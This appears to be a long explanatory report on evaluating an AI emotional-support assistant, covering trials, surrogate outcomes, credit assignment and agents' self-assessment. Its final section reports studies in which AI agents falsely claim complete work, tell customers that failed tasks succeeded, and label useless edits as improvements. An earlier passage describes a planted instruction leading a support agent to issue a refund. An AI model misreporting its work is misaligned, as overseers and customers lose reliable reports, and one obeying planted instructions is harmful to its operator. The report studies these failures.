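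The analysis covered 42 of the 49 people who entered the lottery. The model's picks raised their sense of being able to cope by 0.147 on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.01 to 0.29) at the next check, typically about two and a half hours later. The picks had no detectable benefit for positive or negative feelings. A strict correction for testing three outcomes would require a p-value below 0.017, and the p-value for coping was 0.044. Even if the gain is real, the model may have favoured exercises that work for everyone rather than matching exercises to individuals. Distress also fell slightly over the 40 days, but everyone had the app, so Rauschenberg and colleagues do not credit the app with the fall.

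Whether an action seems to work can depend on which outcome is measured. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) randomised what 25 therapy students did after each of 171 practice sessions with simulated patients. The students gave their highest ratings for learning to an activity in which they compared their own replies with an AI's suggestions, rating it 1.29 points above general reflection without feedback on a seven-point scale (0.29 to 2.29). But in the next session they made less use of strong questions, according to an automated measure. Both results are uncertain because a software fault often kept the prompt for general reflection, the baseline activity, from appearing. Still, an agent that learned from the ratings would have kept this activity, though it might have dropped it had it learned from the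 next session's questions instead.

### What the next outcome leaves out

Suppose each breathing suggestion lowers the user's distress the next morning by 0.1 points, but also irritates her slightly, adding 0.005 points to every morning from then on. After eight weeks and about 28 suggestions, the irritation adds 28 × 0.005 = 0.14 points a day. The trial would barely detect this, because mornings with and without a fresh suggestion carry the same accumulated irritation. Summed over the 56 days, the suggestions give 28 × 0.1 = 2.8 points of relief, but the irritation averages about 0.07 points a day and adds 0.07 × 56 = 3.9 points of distress. The user would have been better off without the suggestions, even though each one looks helpful in the trial.

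An agent can miss benefits in the same way if an exercise takes weeks of practice to work. Qian and colleagues also warn that someone who takes a walk after a prompt may compensate by walking less later in the day.

One remedy is to keep randomizing the actions but measure a later outcome. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, used data from 37 HeartSteps participants to estimate how a suggestion in the first five weeks changed average daily steps in the sixth. Averaged over all decision points, the estimate was 69 extra steps a day, with an interval from −107 to 245. The estimate was 344 (−74 to 761) for the first suggestion and declined for later ones. Qian suggests that early prompts may help to form a habit while later ones mostly annoy, but all these intervals include zero. It would also be surprising if one notification added hundreds of steps a day more than a month later.

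This version still changes one decision at a time and leaves the others random. To learn what a whole pattern of actions does, evaluators have to assign the whole pattern. BariFit, a programme for people who have had weight-loss surgery, combined both methods in one 120-day trial. Five times a day, the programme randomised whether to send an activity suggestion. It randomised step goals only once, at the start, assigning each person either a goal every day or a schedule with occasional days off. The messaging assistant's operator could likewise assign each user to a busy or a quiet schedule for all eight weeks, and randomise individual messages within it.

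### Replaying a run

When an AI agent's own work goes wrong, a developer with a full record of the *run* (the sequence of steps the agent took on the task) can look for the cause more directly by restarting it from any step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that reads a customer's message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Language models are bad at identifying the faulty step just by reading such records, and the best accuracy on one benchmark was about 14%.

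Shah's method reruns the agent many times from a chosen step, keeping the earlier steps fixed and having the same model decide that step again. Suppose the agent issued a refund, and does so again in 40% of reruns from the lookup, 40% from the decision, and 100% from the refund call. Rerunning from the lookup changes the result only because it also remakes the decision. Shah therefore locates the cause at the last step where deciding again still changes the result, which here is the decision to refund.

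This method needs an environment that developers can reset. Shah's demonstrations used imitation tools, and the method does not cover real tools with side effects. The messaging assistant's developers could replay the drafting of a message up to the moment it was sent. They could not replay its effect on a woman who read it, because no one can return her to Tuesday evening, remove her memory of the message and see how she would have slept.

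Simulated users are a partial substitute. Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, describe how the HeartSteps team built simulations from earlier participants' data to choose an algorithm for the next trial. The simulations represent a population, not particular individuals, and they rely on the designers' assumptions for actions that nobody has tried. They can help an operator discard a poor plan before anyone is exposed to it, but the feelings predicted for a simulated user are not evidence about a real one.

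Randomising at intermediate steps works even where replay is impossible, because each run needs to happen only once. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, applied the logic of micro-randomised trials to AI agents. Each time a customer-service agent proposed to use a tool, they randomised whether a stronger model would review the proposal first. From the same runs they estimated the effect of one review when later reviews stay random, the effect of one review with none afterwards, and the gain over never reviewing from following a rule, such as reviewing every order cancellation. The gain from a rule is generally not the sum of the single-review effects, because a review changes what the agent does next and therefore which later reviews take place.

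To check the method, they used 2,280 randomised runs to estimate the gains from nine rules, then tried each rule directly in 456 further runs. Both sets of runs showed a gain from every rule, and for eight of the nine, the direct estimate fell within the 95% interval from the randomised runs. This is encouraging for software, where direct tests are easy to run. With people, an operator would usually have only the randomised data and a statistical model of how the effects depend on each person's history. If that model is wrong, the estimates for untried rules can be wrong too.

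### Dividing a shared result

All these estimates cover only the agent's actions. Suppose the assistant alone would lower a man's distress by 1 point and his doctor alone would lower it by 2, but together they would lower it by 4, perhaps because the assistant reminds him to take the medicine the doctor prescribes.

A helper's *counterfactual credit* is how much worse the result would have been without that helper. Without the assistant, distress would have fallen by 2 instead of 4, so the assistant's credit is 2. Without the doctor, it would have fallen by 1, so the doctor's credit is 3. The credits add up to 5, although distress fell by only 4, because each helper gets full credit for the extra point that required both.

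*Shapley shares*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoid the double counting. Each helper's share is the average amount that helper adds to the result when the helpers join one at a time, taken over every possible order.

| Order | Assistant adds | Doctor adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant first | 1 | 3 |
| Doctor first | 2 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley shares add up to exactly 4. Shah uses Shapley shares for runs in which two steps cause a failure only together. Judging each step alone, with the other error left in place, makes each look fully responsible, so the blame adds up to about 2. Shapley shares give each step half. In a test with a known answer, the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps that caused the failure and almost nothing to a third that did not.

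**An agent deciding what to do next should use counterfactual credit.** Suppose the assistant could spend the same effort on another user and lower her distress by 1.7 points. If the doctor will treat the man anyway, his distress will be 2 points higher without the assistant, so the assistant should stay with him. An agent that used its Shapley share of 1.5 would switch to the other user, and total distress would end up 0.3 points higher. But the estimate of counterfactual credit must reflect what the other helper would really do. If the man saw the doctor only because the assistant urged him to, he would have had no help from either without the assistant, and its counterfactual credit is the full 4 points.

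**Shapley shares are better for dividing praise or a bonus**, because they never add up to more than the total. A funder with £4,000 to distribute would give £1,500 to the assistant's operator and £2,500 to the doctor. But the shares depend on who counts as a helper. If the doctor's treatment also requires a nurse, and the funder counts them separately, each of the three gets 1.33 points, so the assistant's share drops from 1.5 even though it did nothing differently.

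Either calculation needs results for each helper alone and for both together. With 2,000 people, the operator could form four groups of 500 that get neither helper, only the assistant, only the doctor, or both. It could not reasonably forbid distressed people to see a doctor, but it could randomise who is offered an early appointment. The trial would then measure the effect of that offer.

### When no single actor makes the difference

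A result is *overdetermined* when more than one cause would have been enough to produce it. Suppose a user takes an overdose, and her sister and the assistant both call an ambulance, though either call would have been enough. Counterfactual credit gives each caller nothing, even though she might have died if neither had called. Shapley shares give each caller half the credit, which seems fairer as praise.

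To decide whether to call an ambulance next time, the assistant needs to know how likely a relative is to call. If relatives call in 90% of such cases, then across 100 emergencies the assistant's calls bring an ambulance to about 10 people who would otherwise have gone without. That is ample reason to keep calling. The figure holds only while relatives keep calling at that rate. If the assistant and the relatives each stop because they expect the other to call, nobody gets an ambulance, so the operator has to evaluate the arrangement as a whole.

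In a randomised trial of ordinary support, the comparison group accounts for improvements due to help from other people, such as a sister, because people without the assistant get that help too. No operator should randomise whether the assistant calls an ambulance, but it could study what happened to users who were in trouble while the assistant was offline.

Harm can also be overdetermined. Suppose twenty apps each send a man one notification an evening, and twelve or more notifications are enough to spoil his sleep and raise his distress by 2 points. Any one app could stop without changing anything, so a trial run by that app would find no harm. Shapley shares divide the harm equally, making each app responsible for 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1 points. If some evenings are quieter, and the other apps send exactly eleven notifications on one evening in ten, then one more app's nightly notification does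 an average of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points of harm per evening.

The twenty notifications could also all come from the messaging assistant. A micro-randomised trial that added or removed one at a time could find no harm from any single message, even if together they kept the man awake. To detect the harm, the operator would have to cap the nightly total for a random half of its users and compare the two halves' sleep.

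## Estimating effects that appear late

The effect of a cap on nightly messages on sleep would appear within days, but other effects take much longer. Suppose the assistant calms a woman every evening for eight weeks, and she gradually stops calling her friends. Her ratings improve, but a year later the friends have drifted away and she is more distressed than if she had never enrolled. The operator has to decide in week nine whether to keep offering the assistant, long before anyone can see this harm. The invented trial could never detect it, because the waiting group got the assistant after eight weeks, leaving no one without it for comparison.

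A *surrogate* is an early outcome used to predict a later one that matters more. Cancer researchers use tumour size as a surrogate for survival, and school reformers use test scores as a surrogate for adult earnings.

### The surrogate index

One early outcome rarely captures everything an intervention does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a single prediction of the late outcome. The method needs a trial that recorded early outcomes, and older records of other people whose early and late outcomes are both known. It has three steps:

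1. Use the older records to fit a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early ones.
2. Apply the formula to everyone in the trial.
3. Compare the average prediction in the two groups.

Suppose the operator cares about distress one year after enrolment. An older telephone service asked its callers the same questions in week eight and again after a year, and the formula that fits its records best is

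predicted distress at one year = 3.0 + 0.5 × (distress in week eight) − 0.2 × (evenings a week with other people)

In the trial, the assisted group averages 5.5 for distress and 2.0 evenings with other people, and the waiting group averages 6.1 and 2.5. The predictions are 5.35 and 5.55, so

predicted effect at one year = 5.35 − 5.55 = −0.20

Lower distress in week eight contributes −0.30, and the lost evenings add back 0.10. The assistant still appears to help, but only a third as much as it did in week eight.

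Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job programme whose late results they already had. In Riverside, California, in the late 1980s, a lottery assigned 4,405 welfare recipients to a programme that urged them to take any job they could find, and 1,040 others to a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average share of people in work by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers predicted this effect without the later Riverside results, using only the first six quarters and a formula fitted to 13,725 people in three other parts of California. They predicted 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would continue gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the early gains faded. The test was fairly easy, since the six quarters made up a sixth of the nine-year average.

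*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) tested the index on nine trials in poorer countries. The interventions included cash grants, deworming and, in Pakistan, psychotherapy, and the late outcomes were measured 5 to 20 years afterwards. The true effects averaged 0.105 standard deviations, and the index underestimated them by about 0.05, or nearly half, probably because the early surveys missed some of the ways the interventions worked.

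Reading such an estimate as a reasonable lower bound, as Bernard and colleagues suggest, is too optimistic for an agent that may be doing harm. The estimates tended to be closer to zero than the true effects, so the index would probably understate late harms as well as late benefits. The errors also varied a good deal. If they followed a bell curve with the reported spread of about 0.09, the index would overestimate the effect nearly three times in ten.

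### Three assumptions and how they break

The index estimates the effect correctly only if three assumptions hold. *Unconfoundedness* means that nothing affecting the outcomes also influenced who got the intervention, apart from traits the analysis adjusts for. Assigning the intervention by lottery satisfies this assumption. Without a lottery, a job training program might violate it, because ability may affect both who takes part and what they later earn (Hung and Chen, 2026, *The Proximal Surrogate Index*).

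*Surrogacy* means that the intervention affects the late outcome only through the early ones. Two people with the same background and the same answers in week eight must have the same expected distress at the end of the year, whether or not they had the assistant. Smaller school classes can break this assumption if children in them learn social skills that raise their later earnings but not their test scores. The assistant can break it by making people dependent. Two women may both rate their distress at 5, even though one has learned to calm herself and the other relies on the assistant. If hidden dependence adds 0.3 points to the assisted group's distress by the end of the year, the true effect is +0.10 rather than −0.20.

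Surrogacy also fails when a hidden cause affects both the early and the late outcome. For example, callers with supportive families might have been calmer both in week eight and a year later. If family support accounts for half of the 0.5 in the formula, lowering someone's distress by 0.6 points now lowers it by only 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 points next year, because the assistant doesn't change how supportive the family is. After subtracting the effect of the lost evenings, the predicted benefit shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the same problem on online platforms, where ignoring hidden causes can lead a company to raise short-term engagement while driving customers away.

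*Comparability* means that the same early answers predict the same late outcome in the older records as in the trial. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes a case where this fails. In the historical data, further investments followed early gains, so the formula includes what those investments achieved in the effect of the early gains. For example, the telephone service might have offered callers who improved a place in a walking group. If the assistant's operator has no walking group, the formula overestimates the late benefit.

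An agent's own interventions could easily break the link between early and late outcomes. Athey and colleagues imagine records from informative advertisements, where people who clicked often went on to buy. A clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from people who don't want the product, so a formula based on those records would predict too many sales. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the formula would reduce the error, because clickbait does little to keep them there.

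Nobody can test these assumptions with the trial and the older records alone, because the trial lacks late outcomes and the records don't show who got the intervention. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) had late outcomes and knew who got the intervention for 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, and they found evidence against surrogacy and comparability. They note that surrogacy can fail when people keep receiving the intervention after the early measurement. Most of the assistant's users would keep receiving it.

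### The surrogate paradox

In the *surrogate paradox*, an intervention improves the early outcome but worsens the late one. The best-known case involves encainide and flecainide, drugs that suppress extra heartbeats. People who have these beats frequently after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs had been shown to suppress, and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

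Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that patients on the drugs were 3.6 times as likely to die from a disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent (95% interval 1.7 to 7.9). A doctor who looked only at the heart monitor would have thought the drugs were working. Hsiao and Parast (2026) write in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* that the mistake led to thousands of deaths before anyone discovered it.

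People can also apply unfavorable results too broadly. The flecainide review argues that doctors applied CAST's findings to kinds of heart disease that the trial had not covered.

Other surrogates have done better, or failed less badly. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) cites the diabetes drug Jardiance, which regulators approved for its effect on blood sugar and which later proved to reduce deaths from heart disease. It also cites aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that cleared plaque from the brain but did not help patients.

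The paradox can also arise when the average improves but some users get worse. Suppose the assistant lowers distress from 6 to 5 for 1,800 users and raises it from 8 to 9 for the other 200. Mean distress falls by 0.8 points, but hospital admissions over the next year rise if nearly all of them come from people at 9 or above.

Hsiao and Parast estimate the risk of a paradox from several earlier studies that measured both outcomes. They let the link between early and late outcomes in the new study vary as it varied among the old ones, simulate many possible results, and count the share in which the treatment does harm. They call this share the "resilience probability", so a higher value means a greater risk of harm. The assistant could use a much simpler version. If formulas from several older services predict effects that average −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the possible effects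 follow a bell curve, the chance that the late effect is harmful is about 9%. This figure also depends on how closely the older services resemble the new one, and it leaves out the main danger if none of them offered a companion that people could grow attached to.

### What online platforms have found

Online platforms run thousands of short experiments a year and care about results months later, so they know more than most about how effects change over time. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities agreed on at a workshop. Most of them thought effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run. Changes in size are more common. On Pinterest, notification badges raised daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. On the radio service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of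 advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the first 14 days of each of 200 Netflix tests to predict the result at 63 days. Across 1,098 variants, the predicted and measured results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

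That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the measured results showed no significant effect, and a rule that always predicted "no clear effect" would have matched them 79% of the time. The first two weeks also made up 22% of the 63-day average they were used to predict. The early prediction selected only 65% of the variants that Netflix would have launched based on the two-month results, and 21% of the variants it selected would not have qualified. But none of the selected variants turned out to be significantly harmful.

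According to Sigerson and colleagues, reversals are more likely with changes to content quality, with games that press players hard for money, and with some pricing tests. When Facebook sent people only relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site than the comparison group at first, but more after a year. In another test, Facebook switched off several quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month this group was more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more views of content, but after two years it was less active. An agent that learned from the first month would have dropped the quality rules and gone back to sending irrelevant notifications.

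These reversals happened where immediate appeal did not match lasting value. Emotional support may well be one of these cases, since a message can be soothing to read but no help the next day. The general finding that reversals are rare is also less certain than it seems. Sigerson and colleagues say that little systematic evidence is public, and that companies tend to stop tests early when the effects are very large, especially when they are obviously bad, so the experiments that run for a long time are not a representative sample.

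**All of these outcomes measure use or revenue, so they can't show that early gains in wellbeing last.** If the assistant makes people dependent, they will use it more in week two and even more in month six. A platform would record two positive effects and no reversal, even if its users' lives were getting worse. In the Mexican trial of Mindsurf, by contrast, use collapsed while most of the benefit remained. To learn how often early relief turns into later distress, researchers would need many long trials that measure distress. Few exist, and in the UK advice trial people felt better after talking to the AI, but only temporarily.

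### When only a long experiment will do

An operator can reasonably use the index for a small change to a familiar service, such as new wording for an exercise that earlier users practised for years. The index is poorly suited to evaluating the assistant as a whole, because no older service closely resembles the assistant, people keep using it after week eight, and dependence may not show up in the early ratings. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", and an operator can learn a lot from even a few such experiments.

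The operator could limit the experiment to 400 new users a year, chosen by lottery. It would give 200 of them the assistant for the whole year and wind it down for the other 200 after week eight. This would test for dependence directly, and nobody would have to wait a year for help. The operator would predict the difference between the groups from measurements taken soon after the wind-down, and staff would ask everyone in both groups about their distress at one year, including people who had left.

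With 200 people in each group, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.4 points either way. One year's group could therefore reveal a large error in the index, but would probably miss a smaller one, such as a predicted effect of −0.20 when the true effect is +0.10. Combining five yearly groups would cut the margin to about 0.18, enough to detect that error, but only if the assistant stayed much the same for five years. The operator could keep one old version running for the people in the experiment, but would then learn less about the current one.

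*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a check of this kind in a business, with revenue at 18 months as the late outcome. The index combined early outcomes according to how well they predicted that revenue. Once it had more than a month of data, its estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue at 18 months. Choosing whom to target by raw revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy, so the way the index combined early outcomes seems to have mattered. However, Sigerson and colleagues point out that the study had little power to distinguish a policy based on the index from one based on the true outcome.

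Checking a formula takes far fewer long experiments than learning one. To learn the weights from experiments alone, an analyst needs at least as many long experiments as the formula has early outcomes. DoorDash had 196 long experiments, so Hartog and colleagues could predict a new experiment's effect on day 55 from past experiments whose effects developed similarly in the first 20 days. A mental health service will rarely have even ten long experiments.

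The operator also has to repeat the check, because a surrogate can stop predicting the later outcome once an agent optimises it. One workshop participant described a company that finds a link between engagement on day 7 and engagement on day 60. The company then sends a notification every seven days, which raises engagement on day 7 but not on day 60.

### Effects that no trial reaches

Even a fifty-year trial would miss most of what an action leads to. If the assistant persuades a man to go to a party, he may meet someone there and have children who would otherwise not have existed, and their descendants will affect the world for centuries. *The Cluelessness Objection*, on the website Utilitarianism.net, describes a hypothetical doctor who, many centuries ago, saved the life of a pregnant woman who turned out to be an ancestor of Hitler.

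In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used this kind of ignorance to argue against consequentialism, the view that consequences determine which actions are right. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as his article, summarizes his argument that because we have no idea what the long-term results of our actions will be, we have no idea what reasons for action consequentialism gives us. An adequate ethical theory has to guide us, he argues, so consequentialism is inadequate. The post replies that a theory of what matters could be true even if we were bad at tracking it. This reply may be enough to defend the theory, but an agent that has to choose still needs guidance.

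Hilary Greaves offers some of that guidance in *Cluelessness*, where she separates simple cases from complex ones. In a simple case, nobody has any reason to think that the unforeseeable effects favour one option. The woman's descendants were as likely to include someone who prevented a massacre as someone who ordered one, so the doctor could treat these possibilities as cancelling out and decide on the effects he could foresee. The assistant can do the same about the party.

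In a complex case, there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, if millions of people come to rely on AI for comfort, they might become steadier and so better friends to one another, or they might lose the habit of looking after each other. Assuming that these effects cancel out would ignore the arguments for each, and an eight-week trial would provide almost no evidence about their size.

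Both steps have critics. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse than Greaves believes. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) accepts that nobody can independently justify assuming that unforeseeable effects cancel out, but replies to Lenman that all practical reasoning depends on that assumption. Even someone who goes out to buy bread has to ignore the chance that the trip will change history. If that is right, cluelessness is no more of an objection to an agent that tries to reduce suffering than to any other agent.

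The reply helps less with the millions who rely on AI for comfort, because some of the possible effects can be foreseen. Researchers could measure some of these, for example by randomising which towns get the assistant first and checking whether people there, including those who never use it, visit their neighbours less. Such a trial could not show what a generation that grew up with these assistants would be like.

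## Whether an agent can judge its own results

Even when a trial can measure an effect, someone has to plan the trial, run it and report the result. If the messaging assistant does all three itself, its operator can rely on the result only if the assistant investigates well enough to know what happened and reports it honestly.

An agent can report its work accurately and still misjudge its results. Suppose the operator asks the assistant to read the conversations of the 200 users who rated their distress at 9, and to say whether the breathing exercises helped them. If it reads 120 conversations and writes that it read them all, anyone with its log can prove the report false. If it reads all 200, notices that ratings fell after the exercises and concludes that the exercises worked, its account of its own work is true, but the conclusion may still be wrong because regression to the mean would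 lower those ratings anyway.

### Claims about its own work

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models by asking agents to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and checking the logs to see which files each agent had opened. The files all fitted into the models' working memory, and a file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs the agent claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unread files.

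| Model | Runs that left a file unread | Share of those with a misleading report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 96% |

Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, gave misleading reports in 65% to 85% of their incomplete runs. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more candid about unfinished work.

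Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew to check again.

Smyth and colleagues made the reviews long and tedious because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates are probably too high for ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. Of 339 claims that agents took back when a user objected, 69% had overstated success. In one case an agent said it had repaired a database, but its new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The user found out by restarting the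 server and getting the same errors.

Agents also tell customers that failed tasks have succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined simulated customer-service conversations in which a database recorded whether the refund or booking had gone through. Agents told the customer the task was done in 45% of failed airline tasks and 48% of failed retail tasks. Across all the tasks, the rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2, through 30% to 35% for two Claude models, to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to explain in its written reasoning why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Companies have since replaced most of these models. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, the rate was only 3%. Telecom was the only setting that allowed this, so something else about it may explain the lower rate.

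Training may encourage false reports. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two failed attempts to deliver some audio clips. One agent apologised and the other claimed to have delivered them, but an automatic grader that checked only the final state gave both full reward. Agents also make false claims about work that succeeded. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested five models and confirmed between 17 (Opus) and 55 (Sonnet) false completion claims per model, some of them from runs that had passed completely.

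OpenAI tried to correct this in one model by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

A second model can catch many of these claims if it checks them against the log. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a list of common kinds of false claim and had it compare each statement in a report with the log. It scored 93% on a measure that weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally, about 13 points more than when they only asked it to look for unfaithful claims. Advani's judges, which were older models, did far worse. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, because they took a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple program trained on word patterns scored 0.83.

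### Fifty-four claims of progress

A log can show that the assistant sent a message, but not whether the message helped. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes an experiment on this problem, in which an agent edited a website to get more people to sign up. After each edit, a simulator counted how many of a fixed group of imaginary visitors would sign up. The count depended on whether the site had a clear sign-up button, how large the page was, how many steps signing up took and how long the text was. The simulator ran on a separate network, and the researchers confirmed before every run that the agent couldn't reach it.

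A run had six cycles. In each, the agent proposed a change, and a gate either kept it or restored the last accepted version. Park and Choi compared three gates:

- The self-report gate kept any change that the agent called an improvement.
- The judge gate used a stronger model, which read the agent's summary, the full files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions were to demand evidence, reject by default and remember that decorative edits can put visitors off.
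- The outcome gate kept a change only if simulated signups rose.

With three runs per gate, there were 54 cycles, and every run started from about 33 signups. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but signups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them.

| Gate | Signups at the best point | Signups at the end | Accepted changes that did not help | Real improvements rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
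| Self-report | 95 | 77 | 56% | None |
| Judge | 100 | 87 | 44% | 38% |
| Outcome | 113 | 113 | None, by design | None, by design |

In one run under the self-report gate, the agent removed two steps, rewrote the page around a clear button and dropped a verification step, and signups rose from 33 to 47, then 95, then 104. It then added praise from customers, an email box and a named testimonial, and signups fell to 98, 97 and 91. The agent recorded all six changes as improvements.

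The judge's mistakes were reasonable. It accepted a short customer testimonial above the button because it would not get in visitors' way, but signups fell by 10. It rejected two rewrites because they appeared to have broken some links, although they raised signups by 15 and 16. It could work out the size of the page and the length of the text from the files, but not how much either mattered to visitors.

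Park and Choi then gave the same judge a task whose success it could check in the files. The page had to meet five stated requirements, such as having an email box and between 40 and 80 words of text. This time the judge accepted no useless changes. The self-report gate still did badly, since half the changes it accepted achieved nothing. So a capable judge can do well when it can check the evidence, but an agent's unsupported claim of success is unreliable in either case.

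This was a small pilot with simulated users, one agent model and three runs per gate. The 56% and 44% depend on how the researchers set up the simulator, which penalized decorative edits. The contrast between the judge's results on the two tasks is better evidence than either percentage. It also fits an observation from a live web service, where an agent accepted all 57 of its evaluated work cycles over about six weeks while signups, payments and visits were flat or zero. The agent noticed the stagnation, but it judged itself by whether it had produced new analysis, and noticing the stagnation counted as new analysis.

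Suppose the messaging assistant proposes 100 changes, of which 44 reduce distress and 56 don't. If the judge's error rates carried over, a judge that reads only the assistant's account would accept 40% of the useless or harmful changes and reject 38% of the good ones. It would keep about 22 bad changes and 27 good ones, and reject the other 17 good ones.

An outcome gate also has weaknesses. The simulator gave an instant count with no noise, but distress ratings vary so much that a useless change could easily seem to help by chance. The gate can also measure the wrong outcome. When the agent removed email verification, simulated signups rose by 7 and the experiment recorded a real improvement, though the judge had sensibly rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts. An outcome gate on the weekly rating could likewise approve a change that made users more polite without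 reducing their distress.

### Finding a hidden cause

Even an honest agent that can see the outcomes has to work out what is causing them. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with simulated systems such as greenhouses, data centres and hospital wards. In each one, output has dropped for a hidden reason. The agent can adjust about 25 controls and read 26 signals, and it has 15 experiments, each on 400 units, to find the cause and recommend a fix. The names and units are realistic, but what each control does is random, so the agent can't rely on what it already knows about greenhouses.

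An agent passes if it explains the cause correctly and its fix achieves at least 90% of the best available improvement in a true objective that the agent never sees. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models passed in less than 4%.

Every system contains one of nine traps for an agent that relies on correlations. For each trap, the table gives an invented equivalent for the messaging assistant and the share of systems that two of the models fixed, including those where the model could not explain the cause.

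| Trap | Equivalent for the messaging assistant | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Something that accompanies the problem looks like its cause | Distressed users write at night, but poor sleep causes both | 61% | 53% |
| The records leave some cases out | Only users who stay send ratings | 56% | 58% |
| The correlation points the wrong way | Messages help, but the worst-off users get the most | 56% | 38% |
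| Only one control reaches a hidden cause | Nobody measures loneliness, and only local groups relieve it | 83% | 65% |
| A control moves the reading but not the true objective | Asking after a warm exchange lowers the rating only | 78% | 72% |
| Only a middling dose works | One message a day helps, but ten do not | 72% | 37% |
| Two controls work mainly together | An exercise needs a reminder to have much effect | 61% | 3% |
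| Two independent causes | Debt and poor sleep both keep distress high | 6% | 2% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | An exercise calms most users but frightens some | 6% | 0% |

The models did fairly well on the trap in which one control changes only the reading, which is the trap most like a reporting shift. This is encouraging, but an agent could pass by finding the right fix without noticing that that control was useless. The agents also had many signals to compare with the main reading, while the messaging assistant has little besides one weekly rating.

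The last two rows are more worrying, because people in distress often have several problems at once and react differently to the same help. GPT-6 Astra had 18 attempts at each of these traps, so 6% is one success. In the subgroup cases, the agent also had to fix a second cause. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote exactly the right rule for the subgroup three times, but left out the other fix each time.

Chen and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol tested one of the right controls in isolation more than 90% of the time, but tried a working fix in only about half of their investigations. In the rest, they usually lacked the right dose or a second control. Claude Opus 5.5 often stopped earlier, and tested a right control in isolation in only 59% of cases. When a model tried a working fix, it recommended that fix 95% of the time, so recognising a working fix was much easier than finding one.

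Memory was also a problem, because the agents normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When the researchers showed GPT-6 Astra the full history, its pass rate rose from 41% to 56%. Doubling the number of experiments raised Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate by 13 points. A fixed script that ranked the controls by their correlation with output and then tested them repaired 51% of systems, compared with 53% for the best agent. An operator with a simple problem might do as well with the script.

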